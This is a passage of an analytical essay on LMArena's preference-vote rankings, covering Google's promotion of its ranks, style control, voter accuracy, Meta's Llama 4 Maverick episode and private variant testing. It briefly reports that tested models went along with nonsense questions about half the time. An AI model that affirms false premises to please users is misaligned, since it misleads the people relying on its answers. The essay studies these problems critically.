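Only the May gain was large enough for an ordinary user to notice quickly, and it applied to building web apps.

The score of 1,470 meant little by itself. In October 2025 no model on the text table scored above 1,451, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had fallen by at least 19 points, presumably because of new votes and changes to the calculation. Google still advertised scores. In November 2025 it announced "a breakthrough score of 1501 Elo" for Gemini 3 Pro in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, before giving the model's results on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. A score of 1,500 has no special meaning, although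 passing it looks like a milestone.

Journalists repeated the March claim. BGR's *Google Introduces New AI Reasoning Model Gemini 2.5* gave the rank in its second sentence, and Analytics Vidhya called the rank a clear sign of the model's quality and versatility. These articles are good evidence for the third step in Hind's argument, that success in a contest brings attention, although Google would have received plenty of coverage anyway.

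### How "nano-banana" got its name

The code name "nebula" fell largely out of use after the launch, but an image model that Google tested later that year kept its code name as its brand name.

In August 2025 an unreleased model code-named "nano-banana" began appearing in LMArena's image battles. LMArena shows the models' names after each vote, but it uses code names for unreleased models. Visitors who liked the pictures could therefore pass on a memorable name without knowing which company had made the model. By the time Google identified the model as its own, people already knew it as nano-banana.

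Arena added nano-banana to the image rankings on 26 August as Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image-Preview, with the code name alongside. A week later, Arena reported that nano-banana had increased image traffic so much that requests for pictures were appearing in a different contest, where models look at images but can't produce them, and it had to filter those requests out. Google kept the name for later models. Arena's changelog lists nano-banana-pro in November 2025, nano-banana-2 in February 2026 and gemini-nano-banana-2.1 in October 2026.

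Hind's word "viral" fits this case better than it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March, Google publicised a result from the contest, whereas in August the model attracted attention through the contest before Google had announced anything. The secrecy that stops a model's fame from influencing votes also led people to guess about the model. The site benefited too, because for a time it was a place where the public could try the mystery model.

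The nano-banana episode is a poor example of building a model to win the contest at users' expense, though. People wanted nano-banana because they liked what it made, and anyone who asks a model to change the background of a photograph can see whether it has done so. The episode also doesn't show that Google planned the excitement.

On 18 September LMArena introduced a "preliminary" label for models that it had tested anonymously before their developers released them. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes. If the label had existed in March, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably have carried it when it took first place, and "preliminary first place" would have been a weaker opening for Google's post.

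### Do other companies do the same?

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release a model. They examined the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and four Chinese companies. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they featured 231 different ones.

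The researchers multiplied the number of developers that used a benchmark by the number of releases that featured it, and took the square root, because counting mentions alone would favour the benchmarks that the busiest developers prefer. A benchmark that four developers used in 25 releases scores 10, the same as one that ten developers used in ten releases.

LMArena isn't in the resulting top fifteen. AIME 2025 comes first and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. It is followed by GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Ten of the fifteen involve mathematics. Developers agree little on benchmarks below the top few, as 63.2% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

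If arenas had become the main way companies present their models, LMArena should be on that list. But the count probably misses some of its uses. According to its description, the researchers' dataset, *Benchmarking-Cultures-25*, counted a benchmark only if an announcement named it and gave its results in a main table or figure. Google made its March claim about LMArena in two sentences of prose. LMArena's low position shows that companies seldom put the ranking in their main tables, but they may have mentioned it in the text much more often.

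The dataset does include Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated test that uses prompts like those on LMArena and has a language model choose between the answers. Although Baack and colleagues are critical of how companies use benchmarks, they chose the 11 developers partly by how well their models did on LMArena.

Their study shows that companies are just as selective with conventional tests. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer that reported a score had helped create the test. Companies also kept citing Humanity's Last Exam after the research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions.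 More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after that report.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices", which companies choose to suit the story they want to tell. Their work supports Hind's view that companies use test results to attract attention, but it weakens his case about the format, because in 2025 companies mostly used tests with fixed questions in mathematics, science and programming.

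### Launches in 2026

Google has since given other results more prominence. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced Google's October 2026 model with a one-line description that mentions cybersecurity and long tasks but no ranking. On the news site iClarified, Levytam (2026), in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*, led with a different ranking, an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests. Carbon scored 59 on it, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Carbon was also first in LMArena's text ranking a few weeks later, so a weak result there wouldn't explain the change. At launch only selected cybersecurity defenders had access, and a popularity result would have mattered little to them.

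There is less evidence for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. All four have 2026 models in Arena's changelog, but a place in the ranking doesn't show that a company advertised it. The count by Baack and colleagues stops at the end of 2025. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the announcements of five newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Like that count, it takes benchmarks only from the headline tables, so it would miss a rank mentioned in passing. It is unclear whether these four companies still promote their LMArena results as Google did in 2025.

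A Meta speaker quoted by Willison (2025) complained publicly that rankings like LMArena are often skewed towards uses that differ from what normal people do in a product. Meta had reason to be wary after the trouble over its Llama 4 model. LMArena runs many separate contests, so companies that want a first place to advertise now have more chances to get one.

### Did Google build the model to win?

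The March post can't show whether Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro to win votes on LMArena, since a company can advertise a rank without having trained for it, or train for votes without publicly mentioning LMArena.

The May and June posts come closer to evidence about training. Google described WebDev Arena as a measure of how well a model builds attractive and functional web apps, the ability the May update was meant to improve. In June, Google reported the 24-point gain and said it had responded to feedback by improving the model's style, with "better-formatted responses". Formatting can win votes, so some of the gain may have come from presentation.

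Both changes also make sense without any contest, since programmers pay for models that build good web apps and most readers like a well-organised answer. Kilpatrick wrote that the May version made fewer errors in function calling, where a model uses other software to do part of a task. Someone comparing two finished web pages would be unlikely to notice that. The customers Google quoted were also judging the model on their own work. A founding team member at Cognition, which makes programming tools, said it was the first model to solve one of the company's internal tests, which involved reorganising a large piece of code. Google chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of overall quality, but they suggest that it was trying to do more than win votes.

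The fixed tests give a better check. If Google had improved only the model's charm, its lead on LMArena should have come with mediocre results elsewhere. Buntz compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its rivals using figures from Google's own table:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 84.8%* |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7% | Grok 3 Beta, 93.3%* |
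| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 70.4% | o3-mini, 74.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 52.9% | GPT-4.5, 62.5% |

*With multiple attempts at each question. Gemini had one.

The table shows Gemini at its worst because it lists only tests on which a rival did better. Even so, Gemini was close behind in science with a single attempt, and it led on Humanity's Last Exam. These are the results of a strong general model, and Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise found that the June version led across a range of evaluations.

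The last row fits LMArena's ranking less well. GPT-4.5 answered nearly ten percentage points more of the factual questions correctly than Gemini, yet it was about 40 points behind in the ranking. Visitors may have had good reasons to prefer Gemini, such as better reasoning or clearer explanations. But a reader who saw only the rank wouldn't have guessed that GPT-4.5 was more reliable on simple facts.

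Google's later results also don't suggest that it works only for votes. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, four ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but placed seventh for coding on LMArena. If Google were sacrificing general ability for popularity, its model should rank higher on LMArena than on the index.

### Karpathy's complaint

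At the end of April 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote on X that a Gemini model had once ranked first on LMArena by a wide margin, but was worse than what he was used to when he switched to it for a few days. Around the time he tried it, he had found Claude 3.5 excellent in his own work, although it ranked low on LMArena. He suspected that some teams had relied on LMArena scores more than others when making decisions, and had ended up with models that were better at LMArena but not better overall.

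Karpathy was probably referring to one of the experimental Gemini models that Google released in the second half of 2024. He almost certainly didn't mean Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was in first place when he wrote. He didn't name the version, but he said the episode happened a while back, when Claude 3.5 was current, and Anthropic had already replaced that model with Claude 3.7 by the time Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

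His experience is still relevant to Hind's argument because he knows the field well and was using a model with a large lead. But it is one person's impression after a few days, and an expert programmer can reasonably dislike a model that suits most of LMArena's visitors. In that case, the ranking would accurately reflect those visitors' preferences but be of little help to him. His suspicion about the teams is a stronger claim, and testing it would require evidence of how Google chose and trained that earlier model.

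## Do voters reward good answers or appealing ones?

Karpathy complained that a model could please LMArena's voters and still be worse to work with. Because the votes are blind, a model's popularity has to come from its answers. Voters may prefer an answer because it is correct and clear, or because it looks thorough and sounds friendly, and the ranking counts both kinds of vote equally.

### How much length and formatting are worth

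In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked as high as some much larger models, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they deserved. The research group LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, suspected that presentation was part of the reason. Its blog post *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the group's correction, called style control.

Style control covers the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each battle, the software compares the two answers on each feature:

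style difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total measures the difference relative to the answers' combined length. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula gives 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 0.33, because the same 20-token gap makes one answer twice as long as the other.

The software puts the four differences on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

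P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, the z's are the style differences and the w's are their weights. The software fits the strengths and weights at the same time, then ranks the models by their strengths alone.

The software can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because no model always writes answers of the same length. If models win more often when their answers happen to be longer than their opponents', the software gives length a positive weight. A model that usually writes long answers then loses the points it gained from their length.

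| Feature | Weight | Approximate value in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 |

The points are for a difference of one standard deviation, assuming LMSYS used the standard deviation as its common scale, as is usual. An answer longer by that amount should then beat one from an equally strong model about 56% of the time. That advantage is slightly larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over its rivals at launch.

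Formatting seems to matter much less than length. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Some of voters' apparent preference for lists therefore comes from a preference for longer answers.

The correction moved several models a long way:

| Model | All prompts: before → after | Hard prompts: before → after |
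|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models lost the most, so users had reason to question GPT-4o-mini's ranking. But the top model stayed first, and most models near the top moved by only a few ranks. Style made a large difference to some models but didn't explain the whole ranking.

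These tastes seem to last. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported in July 2025 that the style weights had been fairly stable over time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also corrects for length and formatting, and adds a correction for loading time, presumably because people may mark down slow answers.

### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model sorted chatbots' responses by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043.

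Emojis had a weight of −0.004, practically zero. This is evidence against the common belief that emojis win votes, although they probably appear most often in enthusiastic answers, and enthusiasm had a separate weight.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw figures make tone look more important than the weights do, because they aren't adjusted for which models wrote the very positive answers or how long the answers were. Controlling for style and tone together lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, whose tone is drier.

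### What the correction leaves in

The content that makes an answer longer may also make it better. LMSYS gives the example of working through the steps of a reasoning question. If voters reward the reasoning, the formula may attribute part of that reward to length, and a model that explains its reasoning well will lose points it deserved. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to measure these effects. A trial could show different voters the same content at different lengths.

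The tone weights have a similar problem, as one of LMArena's own examples shows. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The sample "negative" answer scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected that answer may have disliked the scolding or noticed the mistake, but the tone classifier records only the scolding.

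Style control also doesn't correct for factual errors. If two answers have the same length and layout but one gives the wrong date for a battle, there is no style difference to adjust for. If voters prefer the wrong answer, its model gains in both versions of the ranking. The corrected ranking is still a useful check, since a model that ranks high in both versions probably didn't get there because of the length of its answers.

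### How often do voters miss mistakes?

In the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues, the founders tested their voters by asking experts to judge 160 random battles again. Each battle was between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the experts did not know which model had written which answer. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

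| Agreement | Battles with Llama-2-13B | Battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the remaining gap, 5 to 10 percentage points, to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

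The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles. Voters preferred it to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. If each had picked winners at random at those rates, with no ties, they would both have chosen GPT-4-Turbo in 72.6% of battles and Llama in 2.0%, agreeing about 75% of the time. They actually agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other comparisons with voters, agreement was above chance, most clearly in the one at 83.1%, where the same calculation gives about 71%.

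The test shows that voters and experts agreed on which model was stronger. It is weaker evidence about close contests, such as those between today's leading models.

A more direct test uses questions with known answers. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. They picked out mathematics problems with a definite answer, had two language models mark the responses, and kept the 2,143 battles on which both markers agreed.

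In 23% of those battles, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. They tended to err on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Voters clearly favor correct answers, but they often choose wrong ones even in a subject where they could check with a calculator.

Both responses were correct in another 67% of the battles, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. Voters therefore chose between two correct answers about 800 times, while correctness could have decided at most about 490 votes. As models make fewer mistakes, more battles will be between two correct answers, and presentation will decide more of the results.

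That isn't necessarily bad, since one correct explanation can be much easier to follow than another. Voters also didn't simply choose the longer response. Jung and colleagues labelled 50% of the winning responses as concise and 48% as elaborate. The voters' favourite model for mathematics, MiniMax-M1, ranked only 19th overall but fourth for accuracy in mathematics, so they had chosen a model that was good at the subject.

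Other judges share this weakness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than brevity because a reader has to know or look up the facts.

Surge AI rechecked 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

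Surge AI sells human evaluation of AI models, so it gains if customers distrust free votes. Its cake pan example is good evidence that bad votes happen, but its 52% disagreement rate is poor evidence of how common they are overall. If every vote had picked a winner, flipping a coin would have produced about 50% disagreement, and voters who did no better than a coin could not have chosen the correct mathematics answer 74% of the time. Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes or who rechecked them. It also treats disagreement as error, although the Berkeley experts disagreed with each other in 10% to 21% of cases. It offers no timing data for its claim that voters spend two seconds skimming the answers.

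### Careless votes and demanding voters

Some votes are arbitrary. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies were often nearly identical, yet visitors picked a winner 79% of the time.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how careless votes could change the ranking. They took 55,000 public votes on 64 models, treated the resulting order as correct, and replaced some votes with random ones. With 10% of the votes replaced, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st. The third model they tracked, Llama-2-7B, stayed in 21st place.

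Random votes favour no model, so on average they shrink the gaps between models. If one vote in ten is random, a true win rate of 64% becomes 62.6%, and a 100-point lead becomes about 90. The order changes because random votes help some models and hurt others by chance. This matters most when models have few votes and similar scores. The models in the experiment averaged about 1,700 battles each. In November 2026 the average in LMArena's main table was about 43,000, so careless votes should now move established models much less, though they can still move a new model with 1,000 votes.

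Nobody knows the real share of careless votes, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim to. They found that it would be hard to filter out such votes by looking for disagreement with the majority. They gave four committed computer science undergraduates clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, 17 of the 20 scores were below 12. Careful raters can disagree this much, so a vote that differs from the majority may come from a careless visitor or from a thoughtful one with different tastes.

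More votes will average out carelessness, but not a liking for longer answers that most voters share.

The 2026 study of voters' rising standards suggests that at least some of them vote with care. Chen and colleagues tracked voters by an identifier derived from their network address and found both that the same people had become harsher and that harsher people had joined. For the same voter, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also harsher by 1.25 points for each month later they joined.

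Voters did not judge more harshly after seeing a stronger model in the previous battle. Their standards seem to have risen slowly as people got used to better AI, which would not happen if most voters were clicking at random.

Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model from the votes themselves, so its steady share of the wins, about two-thirds, doesn't show that voters were right. Voters who consistently preferred long answers would have produced the same result.

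### Harder questions separate the models

If an answer's appeal matters most on questions that any competent model can answer, rankings should change when the questions get harder. In November 2025 LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the hardest prompts, the kind specialists ask. The company's *Studying the Frontier* then compared 139 models' scores on general and expert prompts, with style control on.

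On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460, nearly an even match. On expert prompts, Grok fell to 1,440 and Opus rose to 1,545. With that 105-point lead, Opus should win about 65% of decided battles. OpenAI's older GPT-4o models scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost a median of 9.

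Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but experts also ask different questions. A model could gain because experts are better at spotting errors, or because hard problems expose weaknesses that anyone could see. Separating the two explanations would require experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same pairs of answers. Arena Expert still relies on votes, so an expert's mistake counts as much as anyone else's.

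Jung and colleagues found a similar change in one kind of office work. None of the eight Claude models in their data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. When the researchers used a language model to generate possible reasons for those wins, correctness and precision came up consistently. Few prompts in LMArena's data involve this kind of work, so they have little influence on the main table. About 30% of the prompts concern software and AI, so the table is more useful to a programmer than to a teacher or a nurse.

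### Where preference is the right measure

For personal requests such as a wedding toast, measuring what people like is reasonable. Appeal also matters for factual questions, because a correct explanation does little good if people can't understand it or give up reading it. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has good reason to find out which answers people prefer.

Votes can also show whether people are satisfied with the answers, which the ranking alone does not. In a 2026 talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena's Peter Gostev reported that the share of "both are bad" votes in battles between the top 25 models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models arrived to about 9% in the latest period. If voters' standards have kept rising since 2024, the models have improved more than that fall suggests.

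Preference is a poor guide to facts because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. Gostev gave models about 155 nonsense questions, including one about how much the indentation style of a team's code, compared with the length of its variable names, explains how often the team releases software. The GPT and Gemini models he tested went along with the nonsense roughly half the time. Someone who asked such a question sincerely might well vote for a confident analysis over an answer that rejected the premise.

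The same difficulty arises in specialist work, where the stakes are higher. Gostev found that dissatisfaction with expert answers had fallen less in medicine, finance and law than in mathematics and physics, but those figures include only the failures that voters noticed.

Disputed political questions may have no correct answer, and a vote on them partly reflects the voter's own opinions. Jung and colleagues looked at 81 decided battles in which one response took a side and the other gave several views. The response that took a side won 54% of them, which is too close to half to show a preference either way.

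Votes are an even worse measure of safety. A visitor who asks for help with something dangerous will probably prefer a model that helps to one that refuses, and that help may harm someone who never sees the battle. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had studied helpfulness but overlooked safety, which they said would need a separate evaluation alongside the votes.

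## Can a company climb the ranking without building a better model?

Companies choose which versions of their models voters judge in LMArena's battles. A company can enter a version it doesn't plan to release, or try many versions in private and publish the score of only one. Meta did both in the spring of 2025, when it launched its Llama 4 models.

### The two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 as a set of models that anyone could download. In the launch text, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised the "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" of Maverick, the middle model of three. In the same sentence, it cited an LMArena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second.

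The model that people could download was different from the experimental version. A careful reader might have guessed this from the word "experimental", which also appeared in the model's name in the ranking. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta didn't tell readers the score was not for the freely available model.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed much lower, behind several older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Skila AI, a minor news site, puts it in 32nd place, though the exact figure may be off.

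LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena promised to update its rules, which, as heise online noted, had not specifically forbidden customized versions. Meta told the press that it experiments with many variants.

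Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *The Benchmark Trap* treats this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun was openly critical of Meta and was leaving to found his own company, and his remark was about benchmarks in general, but it fits what LMArena had already established about Maverick.

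Visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, and its rank reflected that. Readers who took the rank as information about the downloadable model were mistaken. The episode is also the clearest known case of a company tuning a model to win Arena votes, which is "arena gaming" in its strong sense. However, Meta gave the public a different version, so the case doesn't show that tuning for votes left users with a worse model.

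### Counting the hidden versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh, Nan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, showed how much testing had come before that second place. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena. They began investigating because Cohere's Aya Expanse model seemed to appear in few battles. They asked LMArena about it in November 2024 and learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model.

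Their audit covers January 2024 to April 2025. Most of its 2 million battles came from LMArena's public releases, but LMArena removes private models from those, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site themselves between January and March 2025. They asked each model with a code name who had made it, and attributed it to a company if its answers consistently named that company. Models sometimes name the wrong company, so the counts are approximate.

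They found 27 private models from Meta, all in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate contest for models that read images. The small company Reka had one, and no university laboratory had any. Because the three months ended just before Meta's launch, the count probably makes Meta look unusual and misses testing that other companies did at other times.

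The order in which models took first place also suggests that companies were testing several at once. A Google model reached the top on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead back a day later. Google probably did not develop the second model within that week.

In its reply, Arena accepted that private testing happened but denied that the testing was secret or reserved for favourites. It had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It said any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle, and large companies entered more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before they began entering variants as an experiment, which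 weakens the comparison.

Each side is partly right about the charge of an "unstated policy". The 2024 policy did cover private testing, but LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies may test multiple variants. A developer who read the old policy would have known that private testing existed, but might not have realised that a rival could enter 27 models.

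### Why the best of many looks too good

Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants. Their scores will still differ, because different voters judge each one on different questions. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be due partly to luck.

The size of the effect depends on how much scores vary by chance. With roughly 1,200 votes per variant, the errors have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so about two-thirds of variants score within 10 points of their true strength. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 15 points too high. The highest of 27 is 2.0 standard deviations above, or about 20 points.

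| Equally good variants | Average luck in the best score, 1,200 votes each | Average luck in the best score, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

The bonus grows slowly with the number of variants, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten. Twenty points is a small difference for users, equivalent to winning 53% of decided battles, but it can move a model up many places in a close ranking. The top fifteen models in November 2026 were only 34 points apart.

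Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and its results are the weakest part of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both can't be right, because the best of 20 should on average score at least as high as the best of 10. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft. LMArena objected to that draft in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, because the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen. They could have produced a gain of any size by changing the width.

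Their experiments on the real site are more informative. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since the gap was 17 points and the margin of error on the difference is about 30. But a company that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from noise, so LMArena's explanation doesn't answer the objection.

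The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap slightly exceeds the margin of error for the difference, about 34 points, so voters probably preferred one version.

### What fresh votes remove

LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes for each, it found that the best score was about 11 points too high. The simple calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is believable. Luck alone could not plausibly produce a 100-point gain.

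LMArena's second argument is that overrating caused by luck shrinks as votes accumulate. After a company releases its chosen variant, visitors keep voting on it, and their votes are as likely to underrate it as overrate it. Suppose the top scorer among 27 equally good variants is rated 20 points too high after 1,200 private votes. Another 1,200 votes would, on average, reflect its true strength and halve the error to 10 points. After 10,800 new votes, the private votes would make up a tenth of the total and the error would be about 2 points.

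This is right in the long run, but companies announce their results on launch day, when journalists write about them and the score may come entirely from private votes. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes. In LMArena's example, about 7 of the 11 points would remain when the mark was removed, because 3,000 of the 5,000 votes would come from the private test.

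LMArena could eliminate this error by counting only votes cast after release. It has made a similar change before. Arena says it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four contests in July 2026 from votes cast on or after 1 July.

### What fresh votes leave

Private testing also lets a company pick the variant voters like most, and fresh votes don't remove that advantage. A company's variants usually differ, because it trains them on different data or with different settings, so voters will like some more than others. If a company tests 27 variants and releases the favourite, that variant will keep most of its lead in the fresh votes.

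Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance errors again have one of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the highest will be about 45 points above the average variant's. True differences account for 400/500, or 80%, of the variance, so on average about 36 of those 45 points are real and 9 are luck. As new votes come in, the chosen variant's lead over the average will fall to about 36 points. A rival that builds models equally well but enters only one version should expect to lose to the chosen variant in 55% of decided battles.

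LMArena sees nothing wrong with this. In a technical note, it separates luck from real differences and calls helping to select the best model "part of a benchmark's job". LMArena told The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps companies build models that suit millions of people. This is hard to dispute when a company is choosing between two versions of a writing assistant, since users get the version they like better.

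The defence depends on what voters reward. LMArena's voters favour correct answers, but they also favour long ones and miss many errors. A company that uses their votes to choose among 27 variants will therefore select for length as well as correctness. The chosen model is better in the sense that people prefer its answers, but it may not be more accurate. More votes wouldn't show whether it is, because they would come from people with the same tastes.

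When one company privately tests dozens of versions of a model and another tests only one, part of the gap between their scores reflects how hard each searched for the version voters like best.

### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from the battles. A developer that runs its own model for LMArena receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computers doesn't see the prompts, but in 2025 it could ask LMArena for a sample. For private tests, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited that sample to 20% of the votes.

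*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose makers released the rest of their work as well as the weights, received 8.9%.

LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The two open groups in the paper add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mainly about whether to count Meta's downloadable models together with those of universities and non-profit laboratories. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined.

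Much of the inequality came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles. The highest figures for xAI and Reka were 22.0% and 3.3%. Showing the best models more often is a reasonable way for LMArena to run a popular website, but it gives the most new information to the companies that are already ahead. Private variants add to the inequality. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

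These prompts are useful partly because many of them recur. In about 197,000 conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates would have cut the total by a fifth. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company with last month's prompts therefore already has some of next month's. Greetings and famous riddles probably account for many of the repeats, and LMArena limits how many votes it counts on the most common prompts.

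### What the 112% figure means

To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the mixture of examples. LMArena data made up 0% of the first copy's examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's.

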